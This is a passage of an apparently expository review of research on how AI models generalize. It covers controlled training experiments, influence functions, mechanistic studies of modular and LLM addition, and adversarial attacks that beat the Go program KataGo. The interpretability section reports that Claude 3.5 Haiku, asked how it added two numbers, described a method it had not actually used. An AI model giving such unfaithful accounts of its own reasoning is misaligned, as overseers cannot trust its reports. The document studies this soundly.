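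These notes and programs are stronger evidence of how a model solves problems than the rules in the ConceptARC study, because Astra could use them in later moves, whereas the ConceptARC models stated their rules as part of their final answers and had no further use for them. But ARC Prize describes selected examples and does not report how often the notes were accurate or how often they relied on a coincidence in the early levels. Researchers could test whether the notes guide Astra's play by altering one, as Pfungst altered his own head movements, and checking whether Astra's next moves change to match.

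## Models trained on known data

A problem written last week may still resemble something in a commercial model's training data, and outsiders usually can't check. Researchers who train a model themselves know every example it has seen, so they can say exactly how a test problem differs from those examples. They can also train two copies of a network on data that differ in only one respect. If the two copies then perform very differently, the difference in the data is probably the cause.

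*LECAT* (2026), a study of how language models learn categories, shows why it helps to know a model's training data. Its results on publicly released models were hard to interpret because those models had learned from such varied documents, so the study trained a new network with 68 million parameters on children's stories and added texts about two invented categories. The texts linked "valins" with being poor and "pezzdens" with being fast. Whatever the network associated with valins must have come from those texts.

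### The database experiment

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, trained two identical networks to turn English requests into database queries. A database's schema lists the names of its tables and columns. For the request "Pull up url from safekeeping copy", the schema contains a table called *backup* with a column called *website*, so the correct query is SELECT website FROM backup. The requests deliberately use synonyms, so a reader must consult the schema to learn that the column is called *website* rather than, say, *link*.

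Both networks started as the same 33-million-parameter model, which had been trained only on short stories that contained no queries. One was then trained on requests with their schemas and answers, and the other on the same data without the schemas, so the second could learn only which names tend to go with which words. Habibi and colleagues tested both on new requests, with and without schemas.

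| Schema in training | Schema in test | Correct names | Whole query correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 93.5% | 72.1% |
| No | Yes | 83.6% | 10.4% |
| Yes | No | 40.4% | 0.0% |
| Yes | Yes | 99.1% | 94.0% |

The network that was never given a schema got 93.5% of table and column names right. Since it couldn't look them up, most of these names and their synonyms must have been in its training data. Only the requests in the "unseen" test data were new.

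Counting whole queries separates the networks better, because one wrong name spoils a query. The middle rows of the table are more revealing. Adding the schema, which contains the right names, cut the first network's score to 10.4%, whereas a network that could read a schema would have improved. Removing the schema left the second network unable to complete a single query. (Some of both drops may come from the unfamiliar layout of the prompt.)

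Habibi and colleagues also looked inside the networks. They wrote 100 pairs of prompts that differed in one word of the schema, such as "price" and "cost", and set three rules:

1. Changing the word must shift the network's preference between the right and wrong names by a minimum amount.
2. Copying the network's internal activity for the original word into its run on the changed prompt, at a single layer, must restore at least 90% of that shift.
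3. The layer that restores it must be the one that works most often across all the pairs.

The network trained with schemas passed all three rules on 76 pairs, and the network trained without them passed on 59. Habibi and colleagues compare this 17-point gap with the gap of about 5 points in correct names, and conclude that inspecting the mechanism distinguishes the networks better than accuracy does. But the gap in whole queries was larger, at 22 points. The network trained without schemas also passed more than half the time, so a pass is weak evidence that a network reads schemas in the intended way.

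The second rule may be too easy to pass. The two prompts differ by only one word, so replacing the activity for that word near the start of the network almost undoes the change. The first three layers accounted for 89% of the schema-trained network's passes. The paper also gives two figures for how much training with schemas increased sensitivity to the changed word, 1.23 and 0.93, so the size of that effect is unclear. The clearest evidence comes from adding and removing the schema, which doesn't require inspecting the network.

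### Three ways for a problem to be new

A request can differ from the training examples in several ways, and some differences demand much more of a model than others. These invented cases use the same kind of database:

| Kind of generalization | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | Requests for a url in many wordings | A request for a url in another wording |
| Recombination of known steps | Requests for a url or a price, never both | One request for both |
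| Longer or new structure | Requests for up to three columns from one table | A request for ten columns, or one that combines two tables |

Interpolation means handling a problem that lies among the training examples. The network without schemas could do this with learned word pairs. Recombination requires the network to use familiar steps in an order or grouping that was absent from training. In the last kind, the steps may all be familiar but the solution is longer than any in training or has a different shape.

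Controlled data make these definitions precise. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) uses 24 functions that alter strings of letters. A combination counts as new only if it appeared in neither stage of training, though the model may have practised each function in other combinations. The prompts name the functions without defining them, so the model needs to have learned what each one does.

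A model may also know a fact without having practised using it. *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026) tested this with chains of relationships between people, such as the employer of someone's sister. Every fact was in the training data, but the researchers withheld some from the worked examples of reasoning. Models trained on a mixture of bare facts and worked examples did better on chains involving a withheld fact than models trained on either alone. Withholding more facts lowered the best accuracy.

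### Longer multiplications

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), an influential early study of longer problems, trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplications of numbers with up to four digits, and separately on logic puzzles and an optimization problem. GPT-3 became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. Training it on the full written working, instead of just the answers, did not fix this.

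Small networks sometimes begin to generalize long after they have memorized their training examples. Researchers have studied this effect, called grokking, in networks trained on modular addition. Dziri and colleagues looked for it by training GPT-3 for 60 passes through the multiplication data, at a cost of $50,000, but the model's accuracy on larger problems did not improve.

They then broke each multiplication into its partial calculations and found that those behind correct answers appeared more often in the training data than those behind wrong ones. Dziri and colleagues infer that the model matched pieces of remembered calculations rather than learning a method. The correlation alone doesn't establish this, since easier problems may both share more pieces with the training data and produce fewer errors. Their more direct evidence comes from products of four-digit and two-digit numbers,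 a size missing from training, where 82.3% of GPT-3's correct answers came with at least one mistake in the working.

Dziri and colleagues also argue that errors must accumulate. If a model gets each step wrong with probability ε, independently, its chance of completing *n* steps without error is

(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>.

If a model has a 1% chance of error at each step, independent of the other steps, it has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. With a 0.1% error rate, the chance is 90%. This argument implies that longer problems are harder, but the length at which a model fails depends on its error rate, which better training can lower. The argument also assumes that a model rarely recovers from a mistake, which is less plausible for models that check their work.

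### Task, length and format

GPT-3's original training data remained unknown. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) removed that uncertainty by training models from scratch on strings of letters. They wanted to know when chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, works on problems unlike those the model was trained on.

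The problems used two main operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. A two-step problem applies two operations in a row, so there are four possible combinations. Models trained on three of the combinations solved 100% of problems that used those three and 0.01% of problems that used the fourth, which repeated the same operation. On those problems, the models wrote the intermediate steps correctly and then gave the wrong answer.

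In another test, the models learned to replace the letters and then move the first one, and were then tested on doing the two operations in reverse order. They got every final answer right but every chain of steps wrong. They had kept to the order they knew, which doesn't affect the answer with these operations. APPLE becomes CCYRN either way. Scoring only the answers would have suggested that the models generalized perfectly. When Zhao and colleagues used a third operation for which order does matter, the models got no answers right.

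Length and format had similar effects. Models trained only on four-letter strings got every four-letter problem right and none with two, three, five or six letters. They often added or dropped letters to make their working the usual length. Inserting, deleting or replacing parts of the prompt also lowered accuracy. Zhao and colleagues repeated the tests on two larger, ready-made models after training them further on the letter problems:

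| Change from the letter problems used in training | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| New combination of operations | 8.5% | 0.01% |
| One step instead of two | 0% | 0% |
| Three steps instead of two | 0% | 0.26% |
| 5% noise in the prompt | 32.3% | 10.0% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that apparent reasoning can be a "mirage" produced by patterns in the training data. Their results show this for the models they trained, but the training data did little to favor a more general rule. If every string has four letters, "write four letters" fits the data as well as "write as many letters as the prompt contains". When the researchers arranged the data so that lengths varied, the models did better on new lengths. Models also quickly learned an unseen transformation when further training included about 15 examples of it per 100,000.

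They support their conclusion with a mathematical bound:

test error ≤ training error + 2*B*Δ + a term for sampling error.

Here *B* is the largest possible error on a problem, and Δ measures how different the test problems are from the training problems, from 0 for the same distribution to 1 for no overlap. If all the test strings have a length that never occurred in training, Δ is 1 and the bound is at least 2*B*. Since no error can exceed *B*, the bound rules nothing out. A model could fail on the new problems, but the bound does not imply that it will. For example, a program that adds by carrying would make no errors on sums longer than any in its training data, even though Δ would be 1.

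### What reinforcement learning adds

Developers now train reasoning models in at least two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to continue text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts problems, and the training makes successful attempts more likely. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities. Yang Yue and colleagues argued that it instead makes existing ones more reliable, while Lifan Yuan and colleagues found that models could learn to solve combinations of functions they couldn't solve before.

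Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled the data for both pretraining and reinforcement learning. They pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on school-style word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems from a chosen range of lengths, and tested it on problems with up to 20 operations. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

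They measured how often a single attempt succeeded and how often at least one of 128 attempts did. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, only the first figure rose, which means the model became more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. After reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, the second figure also rose, both for those lengths and for problems with 15 to 20 operations, which were longer than any in either training stage. The training worked best on problems slightly beyond what the model could do reliably. On problems far beyond its ability, the model rarely produced a success to learn from.

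This result is more encouraging than those from Zhao and colleagues' tests of length. One likely reason is that the pretraining problems varied in length, which favours a method that works at many lengths, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue also tested whether skills carry over to a new setting, for example from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. When the new setting made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning failed there. When it made up 1%, all of it two-operation problems, the model learned to solve problems with as many as 20 operations after reinforcement learning. But the reinforcement learning included long problems in the new setting, so the result shows that the model needed little pretraining in that setting to learn from them, not that it could solve them without training on them.

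Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found a limit to what the second stage added. They used arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 10, wrapping from 10 back to 0, with a new symbol for each number in every problem. Some problems ask for the result of a series of operations, which is easiest to find by working forwards. Others give the result and ask for the starting number, which is easiest to find by working backwards. For example, if adding 3 and then 1 to the starting number gives 3, subtracting 1 gives 2, and subtracting 3 from that gives the starting number, 10.

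They first trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model to imitate solutions that worked forwards, solutions that worked backwards, or a random mixture of the two. All three scored about 80% on problems with two to five steps. After reinforcement learning on problems with six to nine steps, the forwards-only model levelled off at about 60% and the backwards-only model at about 50%. The mixed model reached at least 95%, mainly because it learned which strategy suited which problem. No model developed a strategy that was missing from its earlier training.

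This is consistent with the gains on longer problems, because a model can get better at chaining steps without finding a new way of reasoning. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also saw some improvement in chaining. The disagreement is partly about whether a longer chain of known steps counts as a new ability.

Imitating correct solutions can also make a model narrower. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), a model that learned to copy correct logical proofs reached 89.8% on the kind of problems it had practised, but its average score on other tests fell from 49 to 25. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers on the same prompts improved performance on the other tests. Two controls, one that rewarded the right format and one that gave rewards at random, produced no improvement, so extra training alone did not cause the gain.

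### Tracing answers to training documents

Researchers with access to an ordinary language model's training data can instead work backwards from an answer to the documents that made it more likely. The direct method is to remove one document, retrain the model and see what changes, but repeating that for millions of documents would take far too much computation. An influence function estimates the result without retraining. It combines the direction in which the document pushes the model's parameters, the direction that would make the answer more likely, and how readily the parameters move in each direction.

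In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied this to two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million documents by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones. The mathematical questions involved two-step arithmetic, simple equations or the slope of a line between two points. For each question, they then searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer.

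| Answer found in the top 500 documents | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical questions | 7.4% | 0% |

The top documents for the mathematical questions often explained or used the relevant method. For example, the slope of a line is (y<sub>2</sub> − y<sub>1</sub>) / (x<sub>2</sub> − x<sub>1</sub>). Documents giving this procedure, in mathematics or computer code, appeared among the top 100 for all 20 slope questions given to the larger model. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence others with different numbers. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models drew on descriptions and examples of a method, which they call procedural knowledge, instead of retrieving answers.

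They checked two other explanations. One was that the answers were missing from the 5 million documents, but a search of part of the collection found answers to intermediate steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions in documents outside the top 500. The other was that the questions shared influential documents only because they looked alike. Similar-looking questions that required no reasoning mostly did not show the same pattern, though some of the overlap did seem to come from the format of the working.

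The 5 million documents were only a sample of the pretraining data, so Ruis and colleagues can't rule out that the sample missed rare, highly influential documents containing the answers. A model could also memorize the simplest arithmetic without any one document having much influence, if thousands of documents contain a fact such as 3 × 7 = 21. That explanation works less well for the slope questions, whose influential documents contained the formula. The study also covers only tasks on which the models were at least 80% accurate, so it doesn't show how they approach problems they find difficult.

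### From small networks to frontier models

Most of these networks are thousands of times smaller than the leading commercial models. Zhao and colleagues argue that size makes little difference to their results. They found the same pattern in networks of 62,000 to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch. Larger models learned the familiar problems faster but failed on the same kinds of new ones. The two ready-made models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, failed too.

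The failures of the ready-made models are weaker evidence than they seem, because Zhao and colleagues trained them to imitate solutions to one narrow type of problem, and the logical-proof experiment shows that such training can damage performance elsewhere. Frontier models also learn from far more varied data. If a few examples of a new operation, or 1% exposure to a new setting, can be enough, a frontier model's training may already cover what it needs to solve most problems people give it. The model would then be more useful, but many of those problems would be less new than they look.

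In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested larger models with public training data, the 7- and 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 models, at many points during pretraining. In one test, the prompt contains three easy sums whose answers happen to be 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. A model answers 4 if it continues the sequence and 8 if it does the subtraction. The 32-billion-parameter model was right 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens (pieces of text), 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on common benchmarks stayed steady throughout pretraining.

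On some of these tests, the 7-billion-parameter model followed the misleading pattern almost throughout training, while the 32-billion-parameter model often did not. A researcher who had studied only the smaller model would have underestimated the larger one. But the larger model still showed the same sudden switches on harder tasks. Wen and colleagues suspect that general and superficial methods compete for limited capacity in the network, and that recent training data determine which prevails.

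Scale may also change what reinforcement learning can add. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) notes that earlier studies of chess-playing language models did not examine how the scale of pretraining affects the gains from reinforcement learning. Without such measurements, researchers can't simply extrapolate results from a 100-million-parameter network to a frontier model.

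Successes in small networks are therefore more likely than failures to generalize to larger ones. A small network that trains on problems with at most 14 operations and then solves problems with 15 shows that this type of training can produce a method that works beyond its examples. If the same network fails at 20 operations, a larger one may still succeed.

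## Evidence from the computations inside a model

Two networks can learn different methods from the same data, so knowing all of a network's training data may not be enough to tell which method it uses. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify the method by examining the network's computations.

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer contains thousands of simple units called neurons, and each neuron outputs a number called its activation. Anyone with the model's parameters can record all the activations, but it is hard to work out what they contribute to the answer.

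### Testing a proposed mechanism

A typical test has four steps:

1. Find a pattern of activations that tracks some quantity, such as the last digit of a number in the prompt.
2. Predict how the answer will change if the pattern changes.
3. Change the pattern while the model is running, and compare the new answer with the prediction.
4. Make a similar change elsewhere in the network as a control.

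Suppose a pattern in a model's activations seems to hold the last digit of the second number in 47 + 38. In activation patching, a researcher records this pattern while the model computes 47 + 36, then copies it into a run on 47 + 38. If the model uses the pattern to add, its answer should change from 85 to 83. A simpler technique, ablation, removes the pattern and checks whether the model still gets the sum right, but it doesn't test whether changing the pattern produces a specific, predicted answer.

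The third step is necessary because a network can contain information that it never uses. Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, although a walker does not use that information to find a street. For Yetman, an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can use that information to behave robustly, and the state plays a causal role in the behaviour. Millière and Rathkopf also warn that researchers can extract a familiar concept from a network's activations even if the concept contributes little to the network's output.

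Even a successful intervention may not separate rival methods, as the database-query experiment showed.

### Addition as rotation

The learned mechanism that researchers have explained most completely performs modular addition, in which the count returns to zero after a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 7 + 8 = 3. One way to do this addition is to treat numbers as angles. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 7 is 210 degrees and 8 is 240 degrees. They add up to 450 degrees, which is one full turn plus 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock.

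Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found a network that adds in this way. It was a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the type of network behind current language models. They trained it to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112, with sums wrapping around to 0 at 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 ordered pairs of such numbers for training and tested the network on the rest.

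The network places each number on several circles. Adding 1 turns the position on a circle by *k*/113 of a full turn, and the network mainly uses circles with *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If *x* and *y* are the angles of the two numbers on one circle, the network finds the position of their sum using

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

and the matching formula for sines. It then scores every possible answer *c* by adding up, over the five circles, terms proportional to

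cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113).

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer. A single circle with *k* = 1 would barely separate the right answer from the next number, which would score 0.998. If all five circles count equally, their cosines add up to 5 for the right answer and about −2 for the next number.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its output made its predictions much worse. Keeping only those frequencies and a constant reduced the network's loss, the measure of error used in training, by 70%. When they replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with values calculated from sines and cosines, accuracy did not change. A memorized table of answers would be unlikely to depend so heavily on five frequencies.

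This method is general across the problems the network can receive. The network can't take 113 or any larger number as input, so it can't add numbers that large.

### From memorizing to rotating

The network did not start with this method. It soon got all the training pairs right, but it did badly on new pairs until it had gone through the training data about 10,000 times. This delayed improvement is called grokking. Dziri and colleagues looked for it in GPT-3 and did not find it.

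To find out what happened during the delay, Nanda and colleagues measured throughout training how well the network did using only the five frequencies, and how well it did on the training pairs when those frequencies were removed.

| Passes through the data | New pairs | Change inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Poor | It memorizes the training pairs |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Poor | Rotation gradually takes over |
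| 9,400 to 14,000 | Rapid improvement | It loses the memorized answers |

The main cause of the switch seems to be weight decay, a part of the training procedure that constantly shrinks the parameters. Rotation works with smaller parameters than a memorized table does, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks did not switch.

Accuracy on the training pairs was near perfect before and after the method changed. Accuracy on new pairs was a better guide to which method the network had learned, but it lagged behind the change. By the end of the middle period, the network had formed the rotation mechanism but still failed on new pairs, because the memorized answers interfered with it. Millière and Rathkopf call this mechanistic interference. They consider the objection that such a competence is merely fragile, and reply that researchers can isolate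 the general mechanism from whatever is interfering with it. Being able to isolate the mechanism is a good reason to say it exists, but the network would still have given wrong answers to someone who needed correct ones.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that Varma and colleagues later explained grokking as a competition between memorizing and general mechanisms. They predicted from this that a network could go back to memorizing if it continued training on too little data, and experiments confirmed it. A confirmed prediction supports their explanation more strongly than a good fit to known results. But the review adds that researchers usually derive measurements like Nanda's from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training. They can explain a change in method afterwards, but they can't yet predict when one will happen.

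### Two algorithms with perfect scores

Another network trained on the same task may use a different algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on addition that wraps around to 0 at 59. Some used rotation, which the paper calls the Clock algorithm, while others reached the same 100% accuracy with a method it calls Pizza.

The Pizza algorithm finds the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle and doubles its angle. On a 12-hour clock, the point halfway between 7 and 8 is at 225 degrees. Doubling that gives 450 degrees, and subtracting a full turn leaves 90 degrees, the position of 3.

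This method has a weakness that rotation lacks. The numbers 1 and 7 are on opposite sides of the clock, so the point halfway between them is the centre, which has no angle. The same is true of 2 and 8, so the halfway point can't distinguish 1 + 7 = 8 from 2 + 8 = 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close and give a weak signal. The networks compensate by using several circles, on which different pairs are nearly opposite. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a Pizza network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 33%, compared with 91% for three circles.

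The weakness also helps to identify the algorithm. A Pizza network should be less confident when the two numbers are nearly opposite, while a Clock network's confidence should not depend on the distance between them. Zhong and colleagues found this difference. For individual circles in one network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in outputs, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. A researcher who tested only the Clock formula might have taken 75% as fairly good evidence for the wrong algorithm.

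The algorithm a network learned depended on details of its design, such as how much it relied on attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the input. Many networks used neither algorithm in a recognisable form. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer networks that reached 100% accuracy arranged the numbers in clean circles, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers in lines or complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

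### Addition in language models

Language models mostly learn to add from ordinary text, and their methods are harder to describe. Two teams studied the openly available models GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and members of the Llama 3 family, and came to different conclusions.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues concluded that the language models they studied do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each favour some answers over others. In Llama3-8B, one neuron was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, this rule alone leaves many possible answers. To add two invented rules, suppose a second neuron favours numbers that end in 8 and a third favours numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, the correct answer, fits all three rules.

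About 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to account for most of the model's arithmetic, and 91% of them matched some simple rule. Nikankin and colleagues then switched off all the neurons for one type of rule at a time. Accuracy on problems to which the rule applied fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell by less on other problems. The modest drop fits their account, since the remaining rules would still make the right answer more likely.

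In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) instead found something like the Clock algorithm. In their account, a model represents a number by its position on four circles and a line that together form a kind of helix. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. On the circle of 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 are at the same point, so the position gives the last digit. The circle of 2 separates odd numbers from even ones, and the line gives the rough size.

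To test this, they ran GPT-J on one sum and replaced its activations for the first number with the helix formula's values for a different number. The model's preference shifted towards the answer for the new number. At the best layer, the formula produced about 86% of the shift that the real activations produced. A standard statistical summary with the same number of dimensions produced about 74%. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no causal effect.

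Later layers of GPT-J contain a helix for the sum, from which the model seems to read the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark think the model produces this helix by rotation, but they could not isolate the step that combines the helices for the two numbers being added. They have good evidence for that step's inputs and outputs, but less for the operation itself.

The two accounts overlap. A neuron that responds to one part of the circle of 10 would look like a rule about last digits, and one that responds to the circle of 2 would look like a rule about even numbers. The accounts still disagree about whether the neurons together carry out one procedure or independently make different answers more likely. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that rotation may be only one of several methods in the same model. Their account also fits least well for Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of their three models.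 It got 98% of two-number sums below 100 right, compared with 81% for GPT-J and 77% for Pythia, but the helix for the sum had less influence on its answers.

Both studies cover only numbers short enough for the model to read as a single unit of text. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) attributes a further problem with longer numbers to the fact that a language model writes from left to right, while carrying works from right to left. For example, 347 + 652 is 999, but 347 + 653 is 1,000, so the model must account for the last column before it writes the first digit.

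However, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) reports that tiny transformers trained only on arithmetic learned a procedure that tracks carries and were almost perfectly accurate. In the same paper's survey of 180 language models with up to 405 billion parameters, only 7% could add reliably, and most of those used external tools. The larger models' difficulty therefore seems to come from their training or how they split up numbers, not from a basic limit of transformers.

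### A model's explanation of its own sum

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how one of the company's commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. One path through the network roughly estimated the sum, while another used the 6 and the 9 to work out that it must end in 5. Together these are enough to get the answer, because any ten consecutive numbers include only one that ends in 5. If the sum is between 88 and 97, it must be 95.

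When the researchers asked the model how it had reached its answer, it described the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the 1, which was not the method it had used. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, suggests this happened because the model may have learned to explain sums from explanations that people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing them.

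Beger and colleagues could not rule out this kind of mismatch between explanation and computation in their study of grid puzzles. They checked whether a model's stated rule matched its answer. Claude's explanation would pass that check, because carrying also gives 95, and only the trace through the network showed that Claude had computed the sum differently.

The result applies to answers the model gives immediately. When a model writes out its working first, it can use that text to reach the answer. Millière and Rathkopf cite research by Dutta and colleagues, which found that models do use these intermediate steps. Written working can still be misleading, but it is more closely connected to the answer than an explanation the model gives afterwards.

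Lindsey and colleagues also found that Claude reused parts of this mechanism outside explicit sums, such as when predicting the year a journal volume appeared. This is evidence of a general method rather than a stored answer to one question. But an estimate and a last digit determine a ten-digit sum only if the estimate is accurate to within a few units, so the method must become more precise or add steps as the numbers grow.

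### Orbits without the law of gravity

A network can also make accurate predictions without learning the law that produced its data. The history of astronomy has a similar case. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately in the early 1600s, decades before Isaac Newton explained them with the law

*F* = *Gm*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub>/*r*<sup>2</sup>,

where *F* is the force between two bodies, *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Newton's law also applies to falling apples and the tides, which Kepler's rules for planets do not cover.

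Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated orbits and tested whether it had learned anything like Newton's law of gravity. The model predicted the planets' positions very accurately. The researchers then used an "inductive bias probe", which doesn't require interpreting activations. They trained the model further on small sets of examples from a related task and examined how it extended them to new cases. If the model had organised its knowledge around masses and distances, it should need only a few examples to learn to predict forces.

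The transformer predicted the forces poorly. When Vafa and colleagues searched for a formula that fitted its predictions, they did not recover Newton's law, and they got different formulas for different samples of solar systems. They conclude that the model had learned rules of thumb specific to predicting orbits.

The different formulas are the most telling result, but they may exaggerate how inconsistent the model was, because a search for formulas can return very different results for similar sets of imperfect predictions. The model might also contain information about masses and distances that a little extra training did not bring out, and its original task did not require it to calculate a force. The study is strong evidence that accurate predictions of orbits don't imply knowledge of the underlying law, but weaker evidence about what the model learned instead.

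### Mechanistic chauvinism

None of these networks adds the way a child does at school. Millière and Rathkopf call it mechanistic chauvinism to assume that a model's method cannot be general if it differs substantially from a human one. They think researchers may start by looking for human abilities in a model, but should not require human methods. The test is whether the model's method is robust and works on new problems.

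The modular-addition networks support this warning. Some add two numbers by rotation, which involves multiplying sines and cosines. Hardly anyone would add that way, but the method is correct for every pair the network can receive. Networks that use the Pizza algorithm, which is even stranger, also score 100%.

The case of the language models is less clear. Nikankin and colleagues contrast the bag of heuristics with a "robust" algorithm such as column addition. Having many rules is not a fault in itself if together they solve every problem in the stated family. A better objection is that Llama3-8B makes mistakes even when all the numbers are at most 1,000, apparently because its rules sometimes give the right answer too little weight. The same objection would apply to a person who used those rules.

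The charge of chauvinism does not undermine the orbit study's conclusion if the formulas Vafa and colleagues found fairly describe the network. Those formulas amount to a different law for each group of solar systems, and such a method is not general, whoever uses it. The charge could apply if the study had found only that the network does not use Newton's formula, because physicists themselves have other formulations of mechanics, some based on energy instead of force.

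### Limits of inspection

Several mechanisms can fit the same measurements. The Clock formula's 75% fit to a Pizza network is one example, and the two accounts of addition in GPT-J may be another. To decide between rival accounts, researchers need an intervention for which the accounts predict different results.

These explanations are also incomplete. Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula reproduced only about 75% of the performance of GPT-J's most important neurons. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they looked for rules people can recognise and may have missed others. Both teams ran their patching experiments only on problems that the models got right, so those experiments provide less evidence about how the models fail.

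Researchers often study an approximation of a larger model. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes the method used in the Claude study. Researchers train more interpretable components to imitate parts of the original network, substitute them for those parts, and trace the computation through the resulting "replacement model". The replacement can reach the same answer in a different way, so researchers have to check their findings by intervening in the original.

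All this work requires access to a model's parameters. Outside researchers can inspect models whose developers publish the parameters, but they can't record or change activations in a closed commercial model. Anthropic could trace how Claude adds numbers because it owns Claude. For most of the leading models of 2026, outsiders have to rely on behavioural experiments or on what the developers choose to report.

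## Superhuman Go programs and the search for failures

Researchers who can't inspect a program can still search for problems it gets wrong. This is how researchers found a serious weakness in KataGo, a free program that plays the board game Go better than any person. KataGo's ranking against human players didn't reveal the weakness, because those players had never thought to exploit it.

### The game and the trap

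In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures the group and removes it from the board. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo's weakness involves groups shaped like a ring:

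1. The attacker places a small group of stones, and KataGo surrounds it. KataGo's stones now form a ring.
2. The attacker slowly surrounds the ring from the outside.
3. The attacker fills the ring's last liberties and captures all of it, which is usually enough to win the game.

KataGo has plenty of time to escape, for example by capturing the small group inside the ring. In one typical game, it estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before the tenth move. The attacker began to surround the ring at move 74, and KataGo could have saved the ring until move 189. The expert who analysed the game for *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website about the research, judged that a person would easily see and avoid the trap.

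### Training an attacker

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found the trap by training a second program to beat KataGo. KataGo learned by playing against copies of itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and KataGo then searches possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and better than any person when it uses more than 128 visits.

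The attacker started with a random network and played about a million games against KataGo, whose network stayed fixed. It learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict the replies. Since an untrained attacker would lose every game, the researchers started it against early, weak versions of KataGo, then moved to stronger versions and let them search more.

The first attacker found a different trick. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo without search would sometimes pass while it was losing. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a fixed rule and trained a new attacker, which found the ring trap. The new attacker also beat KataGo without the rule:

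| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Ten million visits can take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

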